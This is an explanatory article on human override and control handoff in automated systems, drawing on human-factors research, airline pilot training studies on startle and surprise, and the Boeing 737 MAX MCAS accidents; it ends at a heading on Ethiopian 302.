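# Human override and control handoff in AI systems: interface design and the risk of relying on one practised action

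## What override and handoff require of a person

An override is a human action that stops, blocks or replaces what an automated system is doing. A driver overrides cruise control by braking, and a factory worker overrides a press by hitting its red stop button. A control handoff is a transfer of control between a system and a person, in either direction, or from one person to another. The two often occur together, as when a pilot switches off an autopilot and then has to fly the aircraft. Most research on both comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and much of it concerns power stations, chemical plants and cockpits rather than AI.

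Some overrides only halt a system, while others hand its task to the person. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They distinguish *interruption*, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from *takeover*, in which the user assumes direct control of the task. An agent may be halfway through an action when the user interrupts it, so its designers have to decide whether it aborts at once or finishes the current step, and how the user can undo what it has just done.

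Many overrides are also temporary. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes a driver whose car is parking itself. She can stop it until a group of children has passed, steer it herself to keep off the soil around a tree, or set it to turn earlier than usual. The automation resumes after each of these interventions, whereas an emergency stop ends the process. Resuming is also a handoff, and if the driver wrongly believes that the car is steering again, nobody is in control. Herrmann wants users to see clearly whether the automation has resumed.

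When a system is working normally, a person is *in the loop* if the system needs their approval before it can carry out an action, and *on the loop* if it acts by itself while they watch and may intervene. (Usage varies, and Herrmann counts people as in the loop if they can intervene in every decision cycle.) The difference matters most when the person is slow, because a supervised system carries on while one that needs approval waits. Current agents offer both arrangements. Users can set rules for when an agent must ask them, and some agents have a "watch mode" that requires direct supervision on, for example, a banking site. Feng and colleagues warn that a person who is watching may not be paying attention.

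### Five steps against the clock

To override a system, a person must notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, choose a response, act, and wait for the effect. The time budget is the time between the signal, or the first sign of trouble, and the moment when action comes too late. If "too late" means the moment by which the effect must have arrived, the override works only when

notice + diagnose + choose + act + wait for the effect ≤ time budget

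with each term in seconds. People do overlap these steps, and they go back to an earlier one when a first guess fails, so the sum is a simplification. It does make clear that the clock runs before anyone has noticed anything. A takeover request, which is a system's signal that a person must resume control, can shorten the first step but leaves the others.

In experiments with drivers, researchers measure takeover time from the signal to the first control action. It therefore omits the time that action takes to have an effect. Suppose a machine must stop within ten seconds of the signal, and the person first acts after seven. If the machine then needs four seconds to stop, it will stop too late.

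A person who reacts quickly enough can still fail at the early steps. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe people who rely too much on an automated system. In an error of omission, the person does nothing because the automation gave no alert. In an error of commission, the person follows an incorrect direction from the automation. In either case, the person may never start the override, even if the stop button is well designed.

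How much of the work a person should do depends on how fast things go wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave rough guidance for industrial plants, favouring automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. This assumes the system has a safe state, a condition in which it can be left without causing harm. An aircraft in flight cannot easily reach one. Manual shutdown is usable where operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, require a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge concluded that if engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

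When the time available is between seconds and minutes, operators may "buy time" with overlearned manual responses. Overlearning means continuing to practise a skill after mastering it, which makes it faster and more automatic. If the emergency calls for more separate actions than a person can make in the time, Bainbridge would give some to the machine and the rest to a highly practised operator. She required frequent practice on a high-fidelity simulator and enough understanding of the system's failures to be sure that the practice covers every category. An airline or a plant can buy simulator hours, but it is much harder to be sure that they cover every category of failure.

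### The cases that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in her paper that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever he can specify. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, including handling rare emergencies, but takes away the everyday work that kept him in practice for them.

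Manual skill is the most obvious thing operators lose when a process is automated. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner sends the output swinging above and below the target. This skill fades without use, particularly the sense of how much to correct and when, so someone who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may perform like a beginner when they take over. Operators take over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. An operator who is out of practice then has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last correction.

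Diagnostic skill suffers in a similar way. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they gain this sort of knowledge by acting and seeing the result, which they can't do in a classroom. They also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might enter the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to find this out. An operator who must step in at once has to decide with minimal information.

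A person must also notice when to step in. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control may also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend can no longer be corrected, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

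This led her to what she called perhaps the final irony: the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people. The five-page paper reports no experiment. Its premises about attention and fading skill rest on other people's studies, mostly of process operators and pilots, and an engineer cannot use them to predict how large the loss will be in a given plant. Later writers have continued to pursue the pattern. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30*, used case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persist. Barshi, writing about aviation, finds that people still struggle with the supervisory role. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, extends the argument to AI assistants by extrapolating from aviation. It concedes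 that very little is known about what happens to people's mental skills when they pass parts of their work to such systems.

Training cannot easily fill the gap. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses, but the overlearned reaction that gives the operator time is a specific response.

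### How practice speeds a response and misdirects it

In the same year Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø laboratory, supplied the vocabulary that researchers still use for this tension. His paper *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* distinguished three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, follows from an intention and then runs smoothly without conscious control. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule or procedure, which they can usually state. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to form a goal, reason from a mental model of the system, and test possible plans in thought or by trial and error. The line between skill and rule is blurred and shifts with training. Rasmussen connected his levels with Paul Fitts's earlier account, in which a learner passes from a cognitive phase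 through an associative phase to an autonomous one.

Practice makes the five steps easier because the situation itself triggers a trained response, with little diagnosis and almost no choosing. This fits a basic goal of Vicente and Rasmussen's *Ecological Interface Design*, that an interface should not force people to think at a higher level than the task demands. By that standard, a stop control is poorly designed if using it requires reasoning.

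At the rule-based level, an instrument reading serves as what Rasmussen calls a *sign*. It activates a ready-made action but does not help the person reason about an unfamiliar fault. Rasmussen illustrated this with congressional testimony from operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979. One had interpreted a high gauge reading as the emergency procedure had taught him to, but the procedure did not cover that event. Another described the crew searching for a procedure that nobody had written. Johnson, outlining Rasmussen's scheme, lists the typical errors at this level as misclassifying the situation, applying the wrong rule, and recalling the right rule incorrectly.

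Those operators did what they meant to do. Other errors are slips, which *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines as actions that the person did not intend. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) contrasts slips with mistakes, which follow from deliberate choices and which people discover only afterwards, from their consequences. The slip that matters most for overrides is the *capture error*, in which a familiar habit replaces the intended action.

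Norman explained capture with a model of how the mind stores actions. Each skilled sequence belongs to a schema, an organised unit of memory with a level of activation and a set of triggering conditions. The more active a schema is, the less closely the situation has to match those conditions to trigger it, so a strong habit can start in circumstances that only resemble its usual ones. In Norman's example, a driver means to stop at the fish shop, and the route there is almost the same as his way home. If the plan to turn off isn't active enough when he reaches the junction, he drives home instead.

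The psychologist James Reason, whom Norman quotes, thought that a sequence of actions becomes more likely to occur "uninvited" the more often and the more recently a person has carried it out successfully, particularly when the mind is busy with something else. Emergency drills have people repeat a sequence, and a real emergency then distracts them. Knowing that an action is wrong does not always prevent it either. *The Psychology of Slips* (Sellen and Norman, 1992) describes someone who put the chain on a door "all the while thinking that it wasn't what I wanted to do".

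Norman worked from roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. Many are domestic anecdotes, and some are pilot errors or accident reports. They show that such slips happen and fall into recognisable types. The rate of slips cannot be calculated from them, because nobody counted the times a habit might have intruded but did not. They also provide little evidence of how a trained crew behaves under threat.

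Still, the theory implies that practising one action can both help and hurt. The *practised path* is the action or fixed sequence that a person has rehearsed until it comes first under pressure. Suppose that it takes five seconds, including checking whether it worked, and that thinking the problem through and then acting takes seventeen. With twenty seconds available, either route succeeds if it is the right one. But someone who takes the practised path in the wrong situation and only then starts to think needs twenty-two seconds, and fails where someone who thought first would have succeeded. This is the favourable case, in which the wrong action wastes time but does no damage. More drill will shorten the five seconds, but it may also make the practised path come first in more of the situations where it is wrong.

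*Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* reproduces Norman's rule that designers should avoid overlapping command sequences, which he based on capture errors. If the response to a rare fault starts with the same movements as the response to a common one, a person who means to perform the rare response may slip into the common one.

### When a program interprets the action

A person who practises an action relies on the control having the same effect each time. A lever that moves a valve through a rod is nearly that consistent. The effect of a *software-mediated control* depends on a program that interprets the person's action, and the program can take account of speed, settings, or another control that someone else is using. The same movement can therefore have different effects at different times. A revision to the program can also change the effect permanently while the control and the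 operator's habit stay the same.

The operator may also be unable to feel the control's position. The lever on the rod moves with the valve, so an operator can check the valve's position by touch, even in the dark. A button that springs back feels the same whether the system has carried out the command, done nothing or registered a different command.

These conditions favour a mode error, which is an action that is right for one state of a system but taken while the system is in another. Norman took the name from text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and lost the normal means of undoing the damage. The user had a sensible intention and typed the word correctly, but was wrong about which mode the program was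 in.

The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* attributes mode error to the combination of a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that treats the same input differently in different modes. Designers can therefore reduce the number of modes or display the current one more clearly. However, they are usually under pressure to add modes, which let one device do many jobs. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*, argue that this flexibility demands more of the human supervisor, who must know more about the system, choose the mode that suits the situation, and keep track of which mode the automation is in and what it is doing. According to Bainbridge, people are bad at the kind of monitoring this last task requires.

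More practice does not prevent mode errors. The person already performs the action they intended, perhaps very well, but the system is in a different mode from the one they assume, so practice only makes them perform it sooner. In a capture error, the person performs the wrong action, and a well-designed control may help by making the two actions feel different.

Feedback can rescue both. Norman reasoned that to catch a slip, people need a way to compare what they expected with what happened, and the discrepancy has to reach them. Bainbridge cited research in which operators under manual control often saw enough of the results within a few seconds to correct their own errors. She also cited cases in which people made the same types of error while setting up automatic equipment but did not get adequate feedback. The wait for the effect at the end of an override is therefore also a chance to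 notice an error. If the control gives no feel and the display shows the command instead of the result, the person may spend the rest of the time budget waiting for an effect that will not occur.

If one computer runs the automation, reads the override and draws the display, a single fault may disable all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The usual defence is a second means of override that shares no hardware, software or channel with the first. Bainbridge endorsed a similar approach for displays, with direct-wired displays for the main process readings and software displays for the quantitative detail. She was concerned that operators practised on computer displays would be in serious difficulty if they lost those displays in an emergency. A backup control raises the same concern, because an operator who has never needed it will be using it for the first time in an emergency.

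## Airline pilots facing rehearsed emergencies at unexpected moments

Airline pilots return to a simulator at fixed intervals, where an examiner checks that they can handle a set of required failures. The rules require standardised checks, and airlines can run training sessions in a similar way, so pilots often know which failure is coming and roughly when. On a real flight, the same failure comes unannounced, and the pilot has to recognise it before the rehearsed response can help.

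Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator for *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). Each pilot faced three events that airline pilots must train for: an aerodynamic stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift; low-level wind shear, an abrupt change in the wind near the ground that can reduce an aircraft's airspeed; and an engine failure during take-off. The researchers compared the pilots' actions, decisions and flying when each event occurred as it did in training and when it occurred in circumstances they had not rehearsed.

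All 18 pilots responded correctly to the familiar versions of the emergencies, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors, and their responses varied much more between pilots.

The same pilots flew both versions, so the errors cannot be explained by weak pilots or by a response they had never learned. They knew how to respond to a stall once they recognised it. Geven attributed the errors to routine drills, which leave out practice in recognising the many forms an emergency can take. Of the five steps of an override, the pilots had rehearsed acting, but their training had removed the need to notice, diagnose and choose.

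The experiment does not prove that predictable training caused the errors. It included no pilots who had trained differently, and surprised people might do worse whatever their training. The unexpected emergencies differed from the rehearsed ones in surroundings as well as timing, so pilots may have failed because they were off guard or because the event looked different. The sample was small, with eighteen pilots who all flew the same type of aircraft. Aviation Week's *NASA: Airline Pilot Training Regimen May Be Too Predictable* describes them as seasoned captains and first officers, which rules out inexperience as the explanation but leaves open how newer pilots would do. People in a simulator also expect something to go wrong eventually, so in that respect the test was probably easier than a real flight.

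### Startle and surprise

Startle and surprise affect a pilot's response differently, though pilots and regulators often use the terms interchangeably. Startle is a fast bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. It begins within about a tenth of a second, before the person has worked out what happened, and a general stress response follows if the threat persists. Surprise occurs when events do not match what a person expected, including when something expected does not happen, and it can build slowly. Someone who knows a loud noise is coming may still flinch at it without being surprised.

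In *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects*, Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) report that startle disrupts simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and that it can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. In an emergency that allows 20 seconds to respond, 10 seconds of clumsy control would use up half the time. The delay caused by surprise is harder to state in seconds because people need longer to reassess the further the situation departs from what they believed.

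Annemarie Landman, a researcher at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO, separated the two reactions in a model described by Inside Science. A pilot interprets instruments and sensations through a *frame*, a structured idea of what is going on that also directs attention. When the frame no longer fits, the pilot is surprised and has to find another by checking instruments, reasoning or trying something out. Stress makes this search harder. If no frame fits, the readings may stop making sense, which adds to the stress.

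According to the New Zealand CAA's *Startle!* (2017), the airspeed readings on Air France flight 447 briefly disagreed in 2009, probably because of ice crystals, and the autopilot disconnected. The plane crashed largely because the crew failed to understand or cope with the conflicting readings.

Incident reports suggest that surprise is more common than startle. Diarra and colleagues cite an analysis of the American reporting database for 1994 to 2013, which contained 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle. Only 37% of the startle incidents involved an intense stimulus such as a loud noise, so many pilots probably wrote "startled" where a psychologist would have written "surprised". Pilots choose whether to mention either reaction, so the counts are a poor measure of how often each occurs.

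Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to measure startle and surprise separately. They had 26 professional pilots each fly eight scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a display that went black. While flying, the pilots listened to spoken numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. After each scenario, they rated how startled and how surprised they had been on scales from 1 to 5.

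For each extra point on the startle scale, pilots responded to the numbers 49 milliseconds more slowly. Surprise had no separate effect once the researchers accounted for startle and differences between scenarios. Even the scale's full four-point range would add only about a fifth of a second. By comparison, responses were 257 milliseconds slower in the engine-failure scenario, where pilots also had to control the aircraft by hand, than in a normal take-off. The pilots knew they were in no danger, so startle in a real emergency is probably stronger. The number-sorting task would also probably miss the main harm of surprise, which is the time pilots spend with the wrong idea of what has failed.

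### Why experience does not guarantee recognition

Pilots with more flight hours slowed down less in Chen's experiment. The correlation was about −0.6, which is fairly strong, but it comes from only 26 people and may partly reflect age. The researchers suggest that experienced pilots can rely on well-practised procedures, which take less thought.

A pilot who can keep up with a side task may still fail to recognise what has gone wrong. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes earlier work in which some pilots with relatively few hours drew on past experience to manage an unexpected event, while some with many more hours could not. It concludes that training should teach pilots how to connect past experience with new situations. It also repeats a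 warning from the airline Luxair's training material that crews may dismiss a sign of trouble because it has always been harmless before. Experienced pilots may be more prone to this mistake because they have seen more harmless instances of a sign than novices have.

Pilots can also be surprised by events whose procedures they know well. Cruit, Kochan and colleagues (2022), in *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures during Unexpected Events*, interviewed 50 American airline pilots for about an hour each. Aircraft system failures ranked first among the events that had surprised them, and the examples included engine failure, which pilots rehearse throughout their careers. Most thought that pilots in general handle unexpected events well. Casner's results are a reason to treat that opinion with caution, since his pilots would have looked excellent to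 anyone who saw only the rehearsed versions.

### What changed when practice became less predictable

In 2018 Landman and colleagues made the comparison that Casner's experiment lacked, between two groups of pilots who practised the same failures in different ways. Twenty airline pilots, ten in each group, flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Each made 14 practice runs: six take-offs with an engine failure, four low passes over a runway with a rudder failure, and four low passes with an engine failure.

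Before each set of runs, the predictable group heard what would fail and how to respond. They finished all the runs of one failure type before starting the next, and the details changed little between runs. The variable group heard only that something would fail, and got the explanation after a first attempt. They switched between failure types, and the timing, the side of the aircraft affected and the wind all varied. Both groups spent about half an hour at the controls. The variable group took longer to name the faults during practice, so an instructor judging by the practice session would have preferred the predictable method.

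The pilots then flew from an unfamiliar airport. The right engine faded to 40% power during take-off, the left engine faltered briefly, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both main failures, but never together and never through to a landing. Slowing down to land was dangerous because an aircraft tends to turn and roll when one engine pulls harder than the other, and below about 80 knots the control surfaces can no longer prevent it. A pilot could avoid this by keeping the speed up, descending steeply with little power, or reducing power on the good engine.

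| Measure in the surprise test | Variable practice | Predictable practice | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Yes |
| Power on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% | Yes |
| Share of the last stage flown with helpful uneven throttle | 46% | 18% | Yes |
| Rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.10 | Yes |
| Rated surprise (1 to 5) | 2.50 | 3.10 | Yes |
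| Rated startle (1 to 5) | 2.10 | 2.65 | No |
| Time to name the engine failure | 22.0 s | 20.5 s | No |
| Time to name the rudder failure | 10.9 s | 24.1 s | No |

Of the eight pilots in the predictable group who missed the runway, four landed elsewhere and four lost control near the ground. Three pilots in that group responded to losing roll control by adding power, which made the problem worse. Adding power is often the right correction when an aircraft is getting too slow, so this may have been a practised response that did not suit the failure, though the experiment was not designed to show why they did it.

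Unpredictable practice did not make the pilots measurably faster at naming the fault, as it should have if recognition were the only thing drills leave out. The variable group seem to have better understood what uneven thrust does to an aircraft and to have used that understanding when landing. But the evidence on speed is thin, because only five pilots in one group and seven in the other correctly named the rudder failure aloud.

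The benefit also did not extend to a different problem. In another test, the airspeed indicator read further and further below the true speed, and the two groups did about equally well. Their basic manual control was similar too. Variable practice thus prepared pilots for new combinations of a problem they had studied, but did not give them a general ability to cope with surprise.

The gap between nine landings and two is large for half an hour of practice, but the test followed soon afterwards and nobody knows how long the advantage would last. The researchers moved three pilots between groups to balance experience, so the assignment was not fully random. They also changed several things at once, including the warning, the order and the details of each failure, so an airline that could make only one of these changes could not tell from the results which to choose.

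The newest simulator studies measure related things but do not repeat either experiment's comparison. Training rules have moved in the direction that both experiments support. Chen and colleagues report that European and American regulators now include startle and surprise in training for upsets, in which an aircraft leaves its normal range of attitude or speed. However, an airline could still meet such a requirement with a surprise that every crew has heard about from colleagues.

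The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR and the airline KLM developed a simple technique for pilots to use when startled or surprised, as part of a study for EASA, the European aviation regulator. Forty KLM pilots took part in a training session short enough to fit into an ordinary recurrent course. The technique is itself a drill, but its cue is the pilot's own surprise, so the pilot can use it before knowing what has failed. It takes a few seconds, which some emergencies do not allow.

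### The case for responses from memory

There is good evidence that repetition helps people retain a response. *Effect of Overlearning on Retention* (Driskell, Willis and Copper, 1992) pooled earlier experiments and found that overlearning moderately improved what people later remembered. The advantage shrank as the delay grew, so pilots, who may wait months between simulator sessions, still need to refresh drills they have overlearned.

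Manual skills may also hold up better without practice than Bainbridge feared. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found that airline pilots had kept most of their instrument scanning and hand control skills, even where they reported little practice. They had more trouble with the thinking involved in flying by hand, such as keeping track of position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This fits the 2013 results, in which the pilots could still perform the response but often did not recognise that it was needed.

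Hancock and colleagues advise pilots both to overlearn recovery responses and to learn the cues that call for them. They also warn pilots against impulsive action. Many of the pilots Cruit and colleagues interviewed described "winding the clock", which means taking time to think before acting.

Aviation reconciles these two pieces of advice by keeping the list of rehearsed actions short. Crews follow a checklist for most emergency steps. *Memory items* are the few actions that pilots take before they open it, because finding and reading the page would use up the time available. If an airliner loses cabin pressure at cruising altitude, for instance, the pilots may have less than a minute before lack of oxygen leaves them unable to help themselves, so they put on their masks first. A longer list would give a frightened pilot more steps to forget or mix up, and would commit the crew to more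 actions before anyone had confirmed the fault.

Pilot instructors similarly distinguish events that need immediate action from those that leave time for a checklist. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, a 2025 study, consulted 35 instructors, who averaged more than 4,250 flight hours. The instructors selected a stall as the urgent event for a single-engine aircraft and an engine failure for a twin-engine one. They consistently rated minor instrument failures as needing attention but no immediate action.

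### When a drill can be trusted

A drill is most useful when the cue is unmistakable and the action is right whenever the cue appears. Few cues are perfect, so the cost of being wrong matters as well. Let *p* be the share of occasions on which the drilled action is right, *B* the harm avoided by acting at once instead of thinking first, and *H* the harm done by the action when it is wrong. As a rough guide, an immediate response is worth drilling if

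*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

The oxygen mask drill easily passes this test. Putting on masks for a false alarm makes the crew slightly uncomfortable and makes it somewhat harder to talk, so *H* is tiny and the drill would make sense even if many alarms were false.

A pilot may recognise an engine failure on take-off at once and still choose the wrong action. Landman's practice runs included failures below 80 knots, when the pilots were supposed to stop, and above 80 knots, when they were supposed to continue. A drill can still work if the pilot learns the failure and the speed together as one cue, which is much easier with practice above and below the threshold speed.

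A stall warning can be unmistakable and still be false. On many aircraft, a stick shaker rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and the pilot should lower the nose so that the wing regains lift. In one of Chen's scenarios, a bird damaged the sensor behind the warning at 800 feet, and the alarm sounded continuously although the aircraft was flying normally. Lowering the nose would have lost height that the pilot could not spare. More practice will not make false warnings less frequent, because their frequency depends on the sensor and its software. Variable training can at least give pilots experience of checking a warning against the aircraft's speed and attitude, though the check delays their response when the stall is real.

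Even a clear and accurate warning does not guarantee the right action. In 2009 the stick shaker on Colgan Air flight 3407 warned of an approaching stall near Buffalo, New York. The captain pulled the control column back, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Diarra and colleagues cite the pull as an instinctive reflex after a startle, which is plausible, although the captain did not survive to confirm it. In such cases, a drill has to be strong enough to override the pilot's first impulse, which may require more repetition.

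Some training experts object to exercises in which pilots delay their response to a stall warning so that they can feel the stall develop. The pilots learn the cues better, but they also practise ignoring the alarm. An instructor could vary when and how the warning comes without rewarding delay, as long as the right response to a genuine stall stays the same. Engineers can still undermine this training later by changing what the crew see and feel when a fault occurs, as happened with the Boeing 737's memory procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

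## The Boeing 737 MAX: software that changed a practised override

An airliner's tail carries a small horizontal wing, the stabilizer, which keeps the aircraft balanced nose to tail. On a Boeing 737 the whole stabilizer pivots through about 17 degrees. The elevators are hinged to its rear edge, and a pilot moves them by pulling or pushing the control column. Pilots use the elevators for immediate changes and adjust, or trim, the stabilizer so that the aircraft holds its attitude without anyone pulling on the column. If the stabilizer moves nose-down when nobody wants it to, the pilots must pull on the column to stay level, and pull harder the further it moves.

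One electric motor moves the stabilizer. The pilots run the motor with thumb switches on their control wheels, and the autopilot and other automatic functions also run it. Two large trim wheels beside the pilots' knees spin whenever the stabilizer moves, and the pilots can turn them by hand to move the stabilizer without electricity. A scale next to the trim wheels shows the trim in one-degree units, with lower numbers meaning more nose-down.

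When the motor keeps moving the stabilizer without a proper command, pilots call it a runaway stabilizer. 737 crews memorize a short procedure for this. They hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and the automatic throttle, set two cutout switches to cut power to the motor, and trim with the wheel.

The 737 MAX, which airlines began flying in 2017, has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation. During development, Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that trimmed the nose down when this angle passed a threshold. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand and the flaps, the panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing, were fully retracted. On any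 one flight, it took the angle from a single sensor, a small vane on one side of the nose. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, neither the flight manual nor the crew training mentioned MCAS.

### Four ways to oppose the stabilizer

A 737 pilot could counter unwanted nose-down trim with the column, the thumb switches, the cutout switches or the trim wheel. MCAS and a wiring change altered the effect of three of them.

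| Pilot's action | Effect on the 737 Next Generation | Effect on the MAX as first delivered, with MCAS active |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the column back | Raises the nose with the elevators and stops nose-down trim | Raises the nose with the elevators, but the trim continues |
| Press the thumb switches | Stops automatic trim and moves the stabilizer back | Does the same, but MCAS can start again five seconds after release |
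| Move the cutout switches | One cuts the pilots' electric trim, the other the automatic trim | Either one cuts both |
| Turn the trim wheel by hand | Moves the stabilizer without the motor, with more effort at high speed | The same |

Every 737 has switches under the cockpit floor that detect when a pilot pushes or pulls the column and block any electric trim in the opposite direction. Pulling back against runaway nose-down trim therefore also stopped it. MCAS could not work with this protection in place, because its purpose was to trim the nose down while a pilot was pulling up towards a stall. Boeing modified the first officer's switching module to disable the block on nose-down trim only while MCAS was active. The column looked and felt the same, and pilots who had never heard of MCAS could not have known that pulling it back would not stop nose-down trim commanded by MCAS.

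The thumb switches still overrode MCAS at once, but releasing them also reset it. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. Boeing had assumed that a pilot who used the switches would trim all the way back to balance. If the pilot stopped short, MCAS added its next movement to the nose-down trim that remained.

On the 737 Next Generation, a crew could cut off the automatic trim and still use the thumb switches to trim electrically. The MAX has a primary and a backup cutout switch, and either one removes all power from the trim motor. The runaway procedure told crews to move both cutout switches on either model, so a crew that followed it exactly would have lost the use of the thumb switches on the older aircraft too. The difference mattered only to a pilot who had worked out that the automation was at fault and wanted to use electric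 trim to reverse its changes.

Extending the flaps or engaging the autopilot also kept MCAS off, but no procedure listed either action as a remedy for it. The runaway stabilizer procedure included disconnecting the autopilot.

### The crew that recovered

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and nobody detected the error before the aircraft left for Jakarta that evening.

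As the nose lifted at take-off, the captain's stick shaker began warning of a stall, and it continued for the whole flight. The false angle-of-attack reading also corrupted the airspeed and altitude on the captain's side, so the two pilots' displays disagreed. The crew retracted the flaps as they climbed through about 1,700 feet. MCAS then trimmed the nose down for ten seconds, and the pilots trimmed it back up. The first officer engaged the autopilot, which stayed on for about a minute. After it disconnected, the automatic trim and the pilots' corrections kept alternating.

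After several rounds the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim, and the automatic trimming stopped at about 10,000 feet. The recorder data show the electric trim and MCAS working again at about 17,000 feet. This fits the captain's account that he set the switches back to normal, saw the problem return and cut the power again. The crew then trimmed by hand until they landed in Jakarta.

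The crew responded correctly but not quickly. The aircraft climbed about 8,000 feet between the first MCAS command and the cutout. They also had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, one more person who could notice the trim wheel. The captain's experiment with the switches gave them good evidence about the cause, but they could gather it only because the aircraft was under control and well above the ground.

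The crew reported the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light for the elevator system, but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches. The next crew faced the same fault without being told how the previous crew had dealt with it.

### Lion Air 610

The following morning the aircraft took off again at 6:20 local time, bound for Pangkal Pinang. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted. Within about 40 seconds the first officer had called out a take-off configuration warning, an autobrake light, and disagreements in airspeed and altitude. He asked whether the captain wanted to return to the airport, but the captain did not answer.

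At 6:21, the captain asked for the memory items for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond. When the controller asked what was wrong, the first officer reported a flight control problem.

The flaps finished retracting at 6:22:33, and the stabilizer ran nose-down for about ten seconds, from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain called for the flaps again and trimmed part of the way back. Extending the flaps kept MCAS off for more than two minutes, though nothing on the voice recorder suggests that the crew connected the flaps to the nose-down trim.

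**6:23 to 6:25.** The captain called for the memory items again, and the first officer asked what they were. He then spent about a minute looking for the unreliable-airspeed checklist and told the captain there wasn't one before finding it on page 10.1. Meanwhile, the flaps began to retract without any recorded discussion. They were fully up at 6:25:27, and MCAS resumed in the same second.

KNKT's log lists 21 MCAS activations in just over five minutes, from 6:25 to 6:30, and the crew trimmed back after each one. In one case, MCAS took six seconds to move the stabilizer from 6.19 units to 4.67, and the captain needed eight seconds on the switches to bring it to 6.27. At those rates, about 0.25 and 0.2 units a second, a pilot had to hold the switch for a quarter longer than MCAS had run to undo its movement. The first officer meanwhile read the checklist aloud and answered controllers, who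 gave the flight eight new headings in under eight minutes. The captain sent for an engineer travelling in the cabin and asked someone to "look what happened".

At 6:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take over. In the published transcript, he does not explain that the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down, or that he had been cancelling the movement for five minutes. MCAS then ran for eight seconds, and the first officer trimmed back for one second.

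**6:31.** The first officer's later corrections were also short. The trim fell from 5.4 units to 3.4 in the first activation and reached 0.3 by the fourth, while the recorded pull on his column rose from 65 pounds to 93 (about 42 kilograms). He called out that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to the controller about altitude, told him it was OK. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the handoff, and all 189 people on board died.

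For most of the flight, the captain's trim corrections worked as an override and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. A pilot who trims as routinely as he did may hardly notice doing it, and Rasmussen would have called this skill-based behaviour. The corrections gave the crew more time, but they also hid the fault from the first officer, much as Bainbridge feared automatic control might hide one from an operator. The first officer then took over the column without the captain's trimming habit, which had been keeping the aircraft level.

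### Ethiopian 302 and the heavy wheel

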